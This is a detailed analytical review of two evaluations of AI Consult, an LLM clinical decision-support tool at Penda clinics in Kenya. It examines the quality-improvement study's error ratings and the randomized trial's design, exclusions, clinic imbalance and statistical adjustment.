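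It is less clear what the officers learned. They may have become better clinicians or better at writing notes that pass the tool's checks, and probably both. During the study, the typical note grew from about 500 to 600 characters with the tool, and from about 400 to 490 without it. One officer wrote in the survey that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". If officers without the tool were picking up habits from colleagues who had it, the study would understate the tool's effect.

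### From relative reductions to errors avoided

To measure the quality of care, OpenAI recruited 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, who rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They knew the visits came from Kenyan clinics and what resources those clinics had, but they had not heard of AI Consult and did not know which officers had used it. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and Korom and colleagues counted a 1 or 2 as an error. The table gives the results for the main period.

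| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors (95% confidence interval) | Approximate error rate without and with the tool | Number needed to treat | Agreement between raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% (21.9–40.5%) | 28% and 19% | 11.3 | 0.26 |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0–18.8%) | 35% and 31% | 27.8 | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) | 35% and 29% | 18.1 | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) | 57% and 49% | 13.9 | 0.22 |

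A relative reduction is the share of errors that disappeared, regardless of how common they were. The number needed to treat also depends on how common the errors were, because it is the number of visits with the tool needed for one visit to avoid an error.

Officers without the tool made a treatment error in about 56.6% of visits. With the tool, the rate was 12.7% lower in relative terms, a drop of about 7.2 percentage points, or one error avoided for every 13.9 visits. The error rates in the table are calculated backward from the published reductions and numbers needed to treat. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the same drop would mean about 29,000 fewer visits with a treatment error.

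The results mostly held up when Korom and colleagues allowed for differences between officers, clinics and patients. The reduction was then 16.8% for diagnosis, 12.2% for treatment and 25.3% for history. For tests, it was 9.8% and no longer statistically significant.

The effect was also larger in visits where the tool could help more. Diagnostic errors fell by 31.5% in visits with at least one red alert about the diagnosis, shown or silent, and treatment errors fell by 18.0% in visits with at least one about treatment. These comparisons are less reliable than the main ones because officers with the tool had learned to avoid some red alerts, so the visits that still produced them may have differed from those in the other group.

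During the induction period, treatment errors fell by only 4.3% and diagnostic errors by 6.4%, and neither reduction was statistically significant. Korom and colleagues take the improvement after March 1 as evidence for active deployment. It is some evidence, but Penda had also made the tool faster and revised its prompts during the induction month, so the results could reflect the coaching, the better software, or both. Test-related errors fell slightly more during the induction period (13.8%) than afterward, which fits neither explanation well.

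### How much weight the ratings can bear

The 16% and 13% figures circulated widely, and some readers urged caution. In *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, Okumu (2026), a Nairobi surgeon who also runs a private medical center, warned against premature celebration and pointed out that two studies of the same tool had produced different results. The record review and the quality-improvement study covered different versions of AI Consult and addressed different questions, and a tool can give some harmful advice while still reducing errors overall.

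*AI-based clinical support in the real world*, from a UCSF group that works on diagnosis, praised how Penda introduced the tool. But it suggested that the error reductions might be inflated, because the baseline error rate was unusually high and the method of measuring diagnostic errors was not standard.

The high baseline mainly affects the number needed to treat. If officers without the tool had made treatment errors in 20% of visits instead of 57%, the same relative reduction would have meant one error avoided in every 39 visits rather than every 14. A rate of 57% also looks high compared with the record review, in which Kenyan doctors had a safety concern about 37% of first notes. But the rating form covered more than safety, and a treatment plan could lose marks for leaving out advice to the patient or a follow-up visit.

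The objection about method is harder to answer. The raters' instructions gave anemia on a blood test as an example of an additional diagnosis that an officer should record, and AI Consult's instructions call for a red alert in the same situation. Missing an anemia is a real error, but the study was partly measuring whether officers followed the tool's advice.

Korom and colleagues trained the physicians and gave them example cases for each score to make the ratings consistent, but the physicians still often disagreed. Two physicians independently rated each of 1,387 visits. Their kappa for treatment was 0.22, where 0 means raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 means they always agree. Since about half of all visits had a treatment error, raters would agree about half the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.22 means they agreed in roughly 61% of visits. Korom and colleagues call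 their raters' agreement fair but not excellent.

Random disagreement of this kind affects both groups equally, so it tends to hide a difference between them rather than create one. It casts more doubt on the error rates, because a different pair of physicians might well have judged far more or far fewer than 57% of the treatments wrong.

As a check, Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the notes with the same form. The models agreed with the physicians somewhat better than the physicians agreed with each other, and their ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors, 21.5% and 19.1%. But the officers' advice had also come from an OpenAI model, and GPT-4.1 and o3 may have given higher ratings to notes simply because they followed another model's advice. Korom and colleagues raise this possibility and cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes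 less reliable once people work toward it.

The physicians and models rating the visits saw only the notes, which is a more serious weakness than the low kappa because it could favor one group. Suppose two officers each count a coughing child's breaths, but only one gets an alert and writes the number down. The children received the same care, but the rater will score the visit with the recorded number higher. Since officers with the tool wrote longer notes, some of the apparent improvement could reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. This applies most to the history, where the reduction was largest, and less to prescriptions, which are actions as well as records.

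A study of another LLM tool suggests that the concern is real. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues had academic physicians review health workers' notes and had other physicians assess care on site. The reviewers of the notes preferred the plans made with the LLM's help, but the physicians on site saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

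OpenAI's role is another reason for caution. It paid for the study, chose the raters, and helped with the analysis and writing. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda, so nearly all worked for an organization with an interest in the tool's success. Random assignment and blinded raters limit how much this could have affected the scores, but they protect less against favorable choices about what to measure and emphasize.

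Even if the ratings are taken at face value, roughly half of treatments still fell short when officers had the tool. One reason, Robert Korom said in The New Yorker's *If AI can diagnose patients, what are doctors for?* (2025), is that officers sometimes know a patient doesn't need an antibiotic but also know that the patient wants one. Another alert will not do much to change prescribing in those cases.

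### Officers' time and opinions

The median visit took 16.4 minutes of an officer's time with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. Visits with few checks took about as long in both groups, but the gap widened as the number of checks grew. Korom and colleagues conclude that officers spent the extra time dealing with alerts, and describe a trade-off between quality and time. Three extra minutes per patient is a substantial delay for a clinic with a full waiting room. In the trial, however, the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

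Nevertheless, all the officers with the tool who answered an anonymous survey said it improved the care they gave, and 75% said it did so substantially. Of these respondents, 58% were "somewhat satisfied" and 42% were "very satisfied". But only 36 of the 57 officers with access replied, and those who disliked the tool may have been less likely to do so.

### What happened to the patients

Penda calls patients eight days after a visit and asks whether they feel better. Among the patients it reached, 3.8% of those whose officers had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). If it were real, it would mean one fewer unwell patient in every 200. Similar shares of the two groups returned to Penda unexpectedly (6.0% and 6.2%) or went to another clinic or hospital on their own (3.0% and 2.9%).

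About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. The response rate was nearly the same in both groups, which is reassuring but does not rule out bias, because different kinds of patients might have answered in each. Korom and colleagues treat these results as exploratory and say the study was too small to detect such a difference. They also mention the short follow-up.

One of their later analyses shows that such measures can mislead. Among patients who had received an inappropriate drug, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate drugs. Patients who leave with an antibiotic they didn't need may feel properly treated, while those who leave with good advice and no antibiotic may look for one elsewhere. If AI Consult reduces unnecessary prescriptions as intended, it could therefore make this measure look worse.

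Staff filed seven patient safety reports about officers with the tool and five about officers without it, too few to compare the rates. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three of the seven, the tool had failed to suggest a safer course, missing a wrong diagnosis of peptic ulcer in a child, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and a positive test for *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium. In three others, it had given a warning that the officer either did not see or did not follow. One of these patients, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, died. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but this was early in the induction period, when alerts did not always appear on the screen.

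In three of the five reports from the other group, the reviewers found that the silent alerts might have prevented the error if the officer had seen them. One of the three concerned a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, who also died. A red alert alone is not strong evidence, because about 40% of all visits in that group ended with one, so about two of any five reports would have one by chance. The alerts in the chest pain case are stronger evidence because they called for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. But the reviewers who judged that this might have saved the patient worked for Penda and already knew that the patient had died.

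## How the trial was designed and run

Korom and colleagues had no follow-up data for about 60% of their patients, and Penda's own staff reviewed the most serious cases. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, research assistants phoned every patient. Independent physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool then decided whose treatment had failed.

The main outcome was public before the first patient enrolled. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (March 2025) describes the calls, the expert panel and the aim of reducing emergency care and return visits for unresolved problems. Publishing the outcome in advance makes it harder for researchers to choose a favorable one after seeing the data. PATH also planned to study whether the tool changed officers' decisions to refer patients for more advanced care, but the only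 referrals in the trial's published results are those of malnourished children to nutritionists.

### Randomizing the officers

The trial's statistician randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it. Each officer kept the same assignment throughout the trial, and patients belonged to the group of the officer who saw them. Randomizing patients instead would have let officers apply what they learned from the tool to visits without it.

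The statistician grouped officers into blocks of four, six or eight and randomly assigned half of each block to the tool, which kept the two groups close in size. If every block had four officers, anyone who knew the first three assignments in a block could work out the fourth and might let that influence which officer to sign up next. Varying the block size made the assignments much harder to predict.

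Randomizing in blocks balances the total number of officers in each group, but not the number at each clinic. For the quality-improvement study, Penda had split the officers within each clinic because its clinics serve different populations. Agweyu and colleagues describe no such step, and the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. In Kawangware, 329 of the analyzed patients saw an officer who had AI Consult and only 24 saw one who did not. In Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

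Korom and colleagues had found that error rates varied notably between clinics, so the raw failure rates partly reflect which clinics the patients attended. The trial's adjusted results therefore deserve more weight than the raw rates.

### Who could take part

Officers were eligible if they were registered with the Clinical Officers Council of Kenya, were seeing outpatients at a Penda clinic, and agreed to use the electronic record for every visit. Both officers and patients gave written consent. Research assistants approached patients before the visit. A guardian consented for patients under 18, and patients aged 12 to 17 also agreed themselves.

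The trial excluded several groups of patients:

- people attending for planned or non-acute care, such as vaccinations, weight checks or routine antenatal visits
- people who could not give informed consent because of impaired mental capacity
- people whom the researchers could not contact afterward, or who did not want to be contacted
- people who needed emergency stabilization or immediate referral when they arrived

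The last exclusion removed some of the patients most likely to die or go to the hospital, so those outcomes were rarer in the trial than across Penda's clinics. The patients were also young, with about 38% under 18 and only 1.5% over 55. About 60% were diagnosed with a fever or an infection.

Penda's clinics never close, but 96% of the analyzed patients came during the day and 94% on a weekday. The trial therefore provides little information about nights and weekends, when an officer may have fewer colleagues to ask.

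### Who knew which group a patient was in

Officers knew whether they had the tool, but patients did not, because the alerts appeared only on the officer's screen. The research assistants who made the follow-up calls and interviewed patients about their satisfaction also did not know which group each patient was in. When seeking consent, the researchers told patients that an AI decision-support tool would assist clinicians, so some patients in the control group may have assumed that their officer had it.

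Recruitment is a weak point in many cluster trials. The officers already had their assignments when patients arrived, so an assistant enrolling patients who knew those assignments could have approached different kinds of patients for the two groups, even unintentionally. Agweyu and colleagues describe blinding for the interviews and follow-up calls but do not say whether the enrolling assistants knew the assignments. The groups look similar on the reported characteristics. For example, both were 56% female and had nearly the same mix of ages.

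### What counted as treatment failure

A patient's treatment had failed if any of the following happened within 14 days of the visit:

- **Return with unresolved symptoms.** The patient went back to primary care because the original problem had not cleared up.
- **Unplanned escalation.** The patient needed emergency care or a higher-level facility, such as a hospital, and this was not part of the original plan.
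- **A safety or adverse event.** This covered a delayed or missed referral, an inappropriate prescription, a missed diagnosis, a life-threatening event, and death.

When the trial began, Bilal Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer and one of the trial's authors, gave GeekWire a shorter list: people returning with unresolved symptoms, emergency hospital admissions, and deaths. He left out wrong prescriptions and missed diagnoses, which are errors in care rather than changes in a patient's health.

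If the panel had counted every such error, the failure rate would probably have been far above 2%, since physicians in the quality-improvement study found treatment errors in about half of all visits. The rate was probably lower because the trial's panel judged only events that had come to light during follow-up. If a child received an unnecessary antibiotic and recovered, there was usually no event to review. The outcome therefore mostly captures errors that caused noticeable trouble within two weeks.

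A composite outcome like this one gives the trial more events to compare, but it counts a return visit for an earache the same as a death. The published article reports only the combined total, so readers cannot tell how many failures were return visits and how many were more serious.

### From a phone call to a verdict

Research assistants called each patient 3 and 14 days after the visit. If a patient did not answer, they called again every day until they reached the patient or until two weeks after the last participant's follow-up ended, which would have been in mid-August. A patient who enrolled in April and was hard to reach might therefore have had to recall events from more than three months earlier. With these repeated calls, the researchers lost track of only about 1% of patients.

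The panel consisted of six family physicians registered in Kenya, each with 10 to 16 years of clinical experience there. They first trained on agreed criteria. For each reported event, two of them independently read a standard summary that omitted the patient's group and anything the tool had produced. They decided whether the event met the definition and whether it was related to the original complaint. A sprained ankle a week after a visit for a cough, for example, would not count. If the two disagreed, they discussed the case, and if they still could not agree, a third physician decided.

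The panel's criteria probably excluded many return visits. In the quality-improvement study, about 6% of patients came back to Penda unexpectedly, roughly three times the trial's failure rate, although the two studies enrolled somewhat different patients. Agweyu and colleagues do not report how often the two physicians disagreed. Because the panel did not know which group each patient was in, inconsistent verdicts would tend to make a difference between the groups harder to detect rather than favor one group.

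### Why 9,000 patients

The researchers expected treatment to fail in 2% of patients without the tool and hoped to detect a fall to 1% with it. They wanted 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the tool really did halve the failure rate. They also accepted a 5% risk of a significant result if the tool had no effect. If every patient provided independent information, a textbook formula would give the number needed in each group:

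(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,313

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the outcome varies by chance, and the last bracket is the difference the trial is designed to detect. Because that difference is squared, a trial designed to detect a much smaller effect needs many times more patients.

Two groups of 2,313 patients make 4,626. To allow for clustering, the researchers multiplied this total by a "design effect" of 1.5, which gives 6,939. They also expected to lose 10% of patients, and dividing by 0.9 to allow for this gives about 7,700.

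The researchers' actual target was 9,000 patients, or about 90 for each of 100 officers. They do not explain why this is higher than the formula's answer. A common adjustment to the formula, called a continuity correction, would raise the answer to about 8,400, and rounding up may account for the rest. The extra patients made the trial slightly more precise.

The design effect depends on the number of patients per officer and on the intracluster correlation, which measures how similar the outcomes of an officer's patients are. The correlation is 0 if patients of the same officer are no more alike than patients of different officers, and 1 if all of an officer's patients have the same outcome. The design effect equals 1 + (patients per officer − 1) × the correlation. With 90 patients per officer, a design effect of 1.5 implies a correlation of 0.5 ÷ 89, or about 0.006.

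That number is small but still allows for large differences between officers. With an average failure rate of 2%, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about one percentage point in officers' underlying failure rates, so one officer might have a rate of 1% and another 3%.

By the same reasoning, randomizing whole clinics would have worked badly. Each group would have had only eight clinics. If patients at the same clinic were as alike as patients of the same officer, the trial would have needed at least 13 clinics per group, no matter how many patients each clinic enrolled.

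The weakest assumption was that the tool might halve treatment failures. PATH announced the 9,000 target on March 11, 2025, while the quality-improvement study was still running. That study later found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. A 50% drop in treatment failures was a lot to expect from effects of that size, because many errors do no harm within two weeks and many patients return for reasons other than an error.

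The control group's event rate was 2.0%, the rate Agweyu and colleagues had assumed. In their discussion, they nevertheless attribute the trial's limited precision partly to a lower event rate than they had anticipated. The large effect they had planned for is a better explanation.

### From 17,626 patients to 9,347

Research assistants screened 17,626 patients, and the main analysis includes 9,347. The table follows the trial's flow diagram.

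| Reason for removal | Patients removed | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| Did not meet the eligibility criteria | 6,713 | 10,913 |
| Declined to take part | 322 | 10,591 |
| Saw an officer who had not consented to the trial | 570 | 10,021 |
| Saw officers from both groups | 306 | 9,715 |
| Had no matching medical record | 13 | 9,702 |
| Withdrew | 11 | 9,691 |
| Lost to follow-up | 90 | 9,601 |
| Saw more than one officer from the same group | 254 | 9,347 |

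Of the 9,702 patients in the middle of the table, 4,888 had officers with the tool and 4,814 had officers without it. Subtracting the withdrawals gives 9,691, the enrollment figure in the trial's abstract. After the last two steps, 4,693 patients remained in the tool group and 4,654 in the control group.

The researchers lost track of 61 patients in the AI Consult group and 29 in the control group. This imbalance is unlikely to matter much. Even if treatment had failed in 10% of the lost patients, five times the usual rate, the trial would have missed about six failures in the AI Consult group and three in the control group.

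The removals for seeing more than one officer are more concerning. In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers keep all participants in their randomly assigned group, whatever happens afterward. This protects the comparison, because the reasons people leave an analysis may be related to their health. Agweyu and colleagues define protocol deviations as visits in which an officer from the other group had treated the patient. They say in their methods that they kept these visits in the intention-to-treat analysis and removed them only from a second, "per-protocol" analysis. But in their flow diagram, the 306 patients who saw officers from both groups are excluded before the main analysis.

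The paper's text and diagram also describe the other 254 patients differently. The text includes them among the protocol deviations, which the researchers removed because it might be unclear which group a patient belonged to or whether the patient's officer had the tool. The diagram shows them separately, as patients who saw several officers from the same group, so both their group and their officers' access to the tool are clear. One possible reason for removing them is that the statistical model links each patient to a single officer.

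Patients who see two officers may differ from the rest. Some arrived near the end of a shift, but the researchers also list follow-up reviews as a reason for such visits. A patient who comes back unwell and sees a different officer is the kind of patient the trial was meant to count. The two sets total 560 patients, while the whole trial recorded 196 treatment failures. If treatment had failed in 5% of the 560, the analysis would be missing 28 failures, enough to shift the result if most belonged to one group.

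The bias may not have been large. The 254 patients were split almost evenly, with 130 in the group with the tool and 124 in the control group. The 306 did not clearly belong to either group, and Korom and colleagues also left such visits out of their study. Removing the 570 patients whose officers had not joined the trial is easier to defend, since the trial was meant to cover only participating officers. Still, the main analysis is better described as a modified intention-to-treat analysis.

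The per-protocol analysis cannot settle the matter, even though it gave the same adjusted odds ratio as the main analysis. It left out only 33 more patients, all from the control group, so the two analyses were very likely to agree.

### How much of the tool reached the control group

If control officers also benefit from a tool, the two groups become more alike and the trial underestimates its effect. Researchers call this contamination.

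The control group's most direct exposure to AI Consult came from an error in the setup of the electronic record, which temporarily gave some control officers access to the tool. The researchers corrected the error after 45 visits and recorded those visits as protocol violations. The 33 patients missing from the per-protocol analysis probably came from these visits, since the error could affect only the control group. The visits were about 1% of the control group's total, too few to hide a real effect.

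Officers in the two groups also worked in the same clinics and could talk to one another, but each saw patients in a separate room, and only those in the group with the tool could open it with their login. Agweyu and colleagues call the risk of contamination low in their methods, but later acknowledge that they could not fully prevent officers from exchanging ideas. There had been some sign of this in the quality-improvement study. Control officers also kept their usual sources of information, and the trial's description does not exclude the use of a chatbot on a phone.

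The quality-improvement study may have been a bigger source of contamination. It ended four days before the trial enrolled its first patient. By then, 57 officers had used the automatic version for up to 11 weeks and had begun to learn from its alerts. Many officers had also used the first version.

Agweyu and colleagues do not say whether they randomized these officers again or how they handled the officers' earlier experience with the tool. The method suggests a new randomization, because Penda had used blocks of two within each clinic and the trial used blocks of four, six or eight. If the same 106 officers were randomized again, about 27 of the 51 in the control group would have had the tool until just before the trial began. One version of the model adjusted for officers' years since qualification and time at Penda, but none adjusted for earlier access to AI Consult.

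The size of the resulting bias depends on how much officers remember. If a third of the tool's benefit comes from lasting lessons, and half the control officers had already learned them, the trial would measure five-sixths of the full benefit. That would make a small effect harder to detect but would hardly hide a halving of treatment failures. The panel also gave higher ratings to the notes of officers with the tool, so contamination cannot have erased the difference between the groups.

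If Penda had instead kept the old groups, the control officers would never have had the automatic version, while the officers with the tool would have started the trial with 11 weeks of practice. The trial would then measure the tool's effect for experienced users, and a clinic that had just installed it might benefit less. A table of results by earlier access would help distinguish these possibilities.

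### Funding and interests

Agweyu and colleagues report that the Gates Foundation, which funded the trial, had no role in the design, data collection, analysis or decision to publish. PATH, the sponsor, was formally responsible for the trial and closely involved in the research. Mateen helped conceive the trial, secured the funding and supervised the work. PATH runs other health AI projects, so it had some interest in a favorable result, though a much less direct one than a company selling the tool would have.

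Two authors, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, have stock options in Penda. Korom worked on the software and, with his Penda colleague Najib Adan, helped to extract the patient records and remove identifying details. Penda took no part in the formal analysis.

The trial had several checks against these interests. Research assistants independent of Penda looked for adverse events, an outside team monitored the trial, and an independent board reviewed patient safety. An ethics committee and the two county governments approved the study. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so the trial went ahead without a device regulator's review.

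The researchers have promised to deposit de-identified data and their analysis code in a public repository within 12 months of publication (by late June 2027). If the deposit includes data from the patients they removed, others could check whether removing them affected the result.

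## Did fewer patients' treatment fail?

Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of the 4,693 patients whose officers had AI Consult (2.2%) and for 94 of the 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%). The unadjusted odds of failure were therefore slightly higher with the tool (odds ratio 1.08). But the main result that Agweyu and colleagues report is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, or 23% lower odds of failure with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The P value is 0.13, meaning that if the tool had no effect, an estimate at least this far from 1 would occur about 13% of the time.

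The raw odds ratio is not significant either. Its confidence interval runs from roughly 0.81 to 1.43, and accounting for clustering would widen it. Neither figure shows a clear difference between the groups, though the two differ in direction.

### How adjustment reversed the direction

The mix of clinics differed between the two groups of patients. Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while Umoja 1 (310 with it and 723 without) and Pipeline contributed more patients without it. If Zimmerman's patients were more likely to return unwell whichever officer they saw, the tool group would have had extra treatment failures for that reason alone.

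An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go.

| Invented clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A (higher risk) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |
| B (lower risk) | 2 of 250 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 32 of 1,250 (2.6%) | 20 of 1,250 (1.6%) |

Treatment fails less often with the tool at both clinic A and clinic B, but more often overall, because most of the tool's patients come from the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The remedy is to compare patients within each clinic, then combine the comparisons. If each group drew half its patients from each clinic, the failure rates would be 1.9% with the tool and 2.5% without it.

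Agweyu and colleagues did something similar for 16 clinics and 103 officers at once, with a mixed-effects logistic regression. In outline, the model is:

log-odds of failure = baseline + *b* × (1 with the tool, 0 without) + clinic term + officer term

The clinic term is positive for a clinic where treatment fails more often than average and negative where it fails less often. The officer term does the same for each officer. After accounting for these differences, *b* is the effect of the tool, and the adjusted odds ratio is *e* raised to the power *b*. Here *b* is about −0.26, which gives an odds ratio of 0.77.

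The officer term also changes how much weight each officer gets. In the raw figure, an officer who saw 300 patients has ten times the weight of one who saw 30. The model narrows that gap, so a few busy officers with many failures could have raised the raw figure more than the adjusted one.

### How large the imbalance had to be

The two odds ratios can both be right only if the tool group started with patients at higher risk. Dividing 1.08 by 0.77 gives 1.4, so the tool group's underlying risk must have been about 40% higher, or 2.8% compared with 2.0%. If so, about 130 patients in that group would have had a treatment failure without the tool, compared with the 102 who did with it.

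The mix of clinics is one possible explanation. Eight of the 16 clinics each made up a larger share of the tool group than of the control group, and together they supplied 70% of the tool group's patients and 32% of the control group's. For this to be the whole explanation, the underlying failure rate would have to be about 3.5% at those eight clinics and 1.3% at the other eight. If only Zimmerman had an unusual rate, that rate would have to be about 7%, compared with 1.5% at the other clinics.

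Such gaps are possible because the clinics serve different neighborhoods, and patients in one area may be quicker to come back or may have more clinics nearby. Still, 3.5% against 1.3% is a wide gap between two averages over eight clinics each, and it would have had to coincide by chance with the assignment of officers. The published article lists the number of patients at each clinic but not the number of failures, so readers cannot check whether the gap existed.

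### Whether to believe the adjusted figure

The case for the adjusted figure is strong in principle. The trial's table of patients shows an imbalance between clinics, and a comparison that ignores it partly compares Zimmerman with Pipeline. The tool could hardly have influenced which clinic a patient went to, so adjusting for clinic does not remove any of the tool's effect. An analysis of a cluster trial also has to allow for clustering, or its confidence interval will be too narrow, so the raw odds ratio of 1.08 could not have been the trial's main result.

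However, adjustment moved the estimate substantially, from 1.08 to 0.77. On the logarithmic scale that the model uses, this shift is about twice the standard error of the adjusted estimate. Adjustment usually changes the result of a large randomized trial much less, because randomization has already mostly balanced the groups. But this trial randomized only 103 officers, who saw very different numbers of patients.

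The correction also depends on few events at the clinics where it matters most. At the average failure rate, Zimmerman's 401 control patients would have had about eight failures and Pipeline's 90 tool patients about two. Two or three more failures at either clinic, or a different verdict from the expert panel on a few borderline cases, would noticeably change the model's estimate for that clinic.

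The model treats clinics as "random effects", which means it pulls each clinic's estimated risk toward the average, and pulls harder where there is less data. This keeps a few failures from having too much influence on a clinic's estimate, but it also leaves part of the imbalance uncorrected. If differences between clinics explain the reversal, a stricter analysis that compared patients only within clinics might put the odds ratio below 0.77, though with a wider interval. Agweyu and colleagues do not report such an analysis, but it would be easy to run once the data are public.

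A team that tried several models could pick the one that favored the tool, so it also matters whether the researchers chose theirs in advance. Their protocol and statistical analysis plan are on Zenodo, a public research archive, so anyone can compare the plan with the article. In the article, they call the subgroup analyses prespecified and several others post hoc, meaning they thought of them after the trial was under way. They give the main model neither label. PATH's public summary from before enrollment does not describe a statistical method.

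Other evidence suggests that the researchers did not choose the model for its result. Their sample-size calculation already allowed for clustering by officer, and they used random effects for officers and clinics in all their main comparisons, including ones that did not favor the tool. If they had wanted the most favorable model, they would probably have led with the version described below that came closer to significance.

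The adjusted odds ratio is therefore the better of the two estimates, but its interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts only for chance and assumes that the model is right. The trial did not detect a difference with or without the adjustment, and any suggestion of benefit depends on the adjustment.

### What the estimate means for patients

Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. At that rate, about 200 patients would need to see an officer with the tool to prevent one failure. The 95% credible interval, from a Bayesian version of the model, runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more.

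The favorable end of that range, 13 fewer failures per 1,000, looks too optimistic. It would be a 65% drop from a failure rate of 20 per 1,000. The lower end of the main confidence interval, an odds ratio of 0.55, corresponds to only about nine fewer. The Bayesian range probably also includes uncertainty about the underlying failure rate, which the odds ratio leaves out.

Even a reduction of five treatment failures per 1,000 patients could matter, because the model costs little to use and Penda handles many visits. The model's charges averaged four US cents per patient, so avoiding one failure in 200 patients would cost $8, not counting the software or the officers' training. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, five fewer failures per 1,000 would mean about 2,000 avoided. That total is only illustrative, because the trial did not cover every kind of visit.

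### Results by patient, clinic and subgroup

A second version of the model also adjusted for the patient's age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit, and the officer's experience. The odds ratio fell to 0.72 (interval 0.50 to 1.03, P = 0.07). The two groups of patients were already similar in age, sex and diagnosis, so the model had little imbalance in those to correct. The result is some reassurance that the estimate does not depend on those details, but it is not independent support because it uses the same patients and the same terms for clinics and officers.

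The researchers also estimated the effect for each clinic. The combined odds ratio was 0.76, with a credible interval from 0.50 to 1.12, and the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the tool. The method assumes that the clinics' effects resemble one another and pulls each clinic's estimate toward the shared average, so the 14 estimates are not separate confirmations. Kawangware, for example, had only 24 patients in the control group. At a failure rate of 2%, there is about a 60% chance that none of them had a treatment failure, in which case Kawangware's own data could not yield a usable odds ratio. Nearly all of its estimate must come from the other 15 clinics.

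The trial was too small to show much about whether the tool works better in some clinics than in others. Agweyu and colleagues estimate τ, the standard deviation of the clinics' effects on the logarithmic scale, at 0.22, and describe the variation between clinics as low. With that value, most clinics' true odds ratios would lie between about 0.5 and 1.2. But the credible interval for τ runs from 0.01, which would mean the tool works almost equally well everywhere, to 0.67, which would mean the odds ratios could range from about 0.2 at one clinic to nearly 3 at another.

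The researchers found no sign that the effect differed between children and adults, night and day, weekends and weekdays, or patients with and without the "sentinel" conditions (high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and malnutrition) that the trial followed separately, but there were too few treatment failures to rule out such differences. At the average failure rate, treatment would have failed for seven or eight of the 356 night patients and about 12 of the 561 weekend patients. Only the comparison of 3,553 children with 5,794 adults had a reasonable number of failures, and even there the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the odds ratio in one group was more than twice that in the other.

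### What "not significant" leaves open

The trial leaves open whether the tool reduces treatment failure. The estimated odds ratio is 0.77, and its interval, from 0.55 to 1.08, is compatible with a 45% reduction in the odds of failure, no effect, or an 8% increase. An odds ratio of 0.59, a 41% reduction, fits the data as well as an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no effect. The data therefore do not support the firm statement in Agweyu and colleagues' abstract that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure within 14 days".

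The Bayesian analysis gave an odds ratio of 0.76, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.12, which implies a roughly 90% probability that the tool reduces treatment failures at all. That is well short of the usual standard of proof, but far from evidence of no effect. The doubts about the adjustment also apply to this probability, which would be below 50% on the raw numbers.

Elsewhere in the article, the researchers say more carefully that large effects are unlikely and that smaller ones remain possible. They are right that a large benefit is unlikely, whichever analysis one prefers. The halving they hoped to detect corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.49, which lies outside the main confidence interval and just outside the other two. The raw figures make a halving even less plausible.

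The choice of analysis matters more for harm. The adjusted interval makes an increase in the failure rate of more than 8% unlikely, but the raw interval extends to an increase of 43%. Confidence that AI Consult did not raise the failure rate by, say, 20% therefore depends on the adjustment.

### Why the trial could not detect a modest effect

Agweyu and colleagues attribute the limited precision partly to a low event rate, but the control group's rate matched their plan. The plan implied about 135 failures among 9,000 patients if the tool worked as hoped, and 180 if it had no effect. The trial recorded 196. Clustering did not reduce precision more than expected either. Comparing the widths of the adjusted and raw intervals suggests a design effect of about 1.4, close to the planned 1.5.

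The trial ran as designed, but it could reliably detect only a very large effect. With the precision it achieved, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in treatment failure of about 38% or more. If the true reduction is 23%, a trial of this size would reach statistical significance only about one time in three.

The required sample size grows quickly as the expected effect gets smaller. The table uses the formula and assumptions from the trial's planning and changes only the size of the effect.

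| True reduction in failures | Failure rate with the tool | Patients needed | Officers needed, at 90 patients each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00% | 7,700 | 86 |
| 35% | 1.30% | 17,300 | 190 |
| 23% | 1.54% | 43,000 | 480 |
| 13% | 1.74% | 142,000 | 1,580 |

Detecting a 23% reduction would thus need more than four times as many patients as the trial enrolled. Scaling up from the trial's actual precision gives a slightly lower figure of about 32,000, before allowing for patients lost to follow-up. A trial of either size would be large but not unrealistic, since the quality-improvement study covered nearly 40,000 visits in under three months, though with far less complete follow-up.

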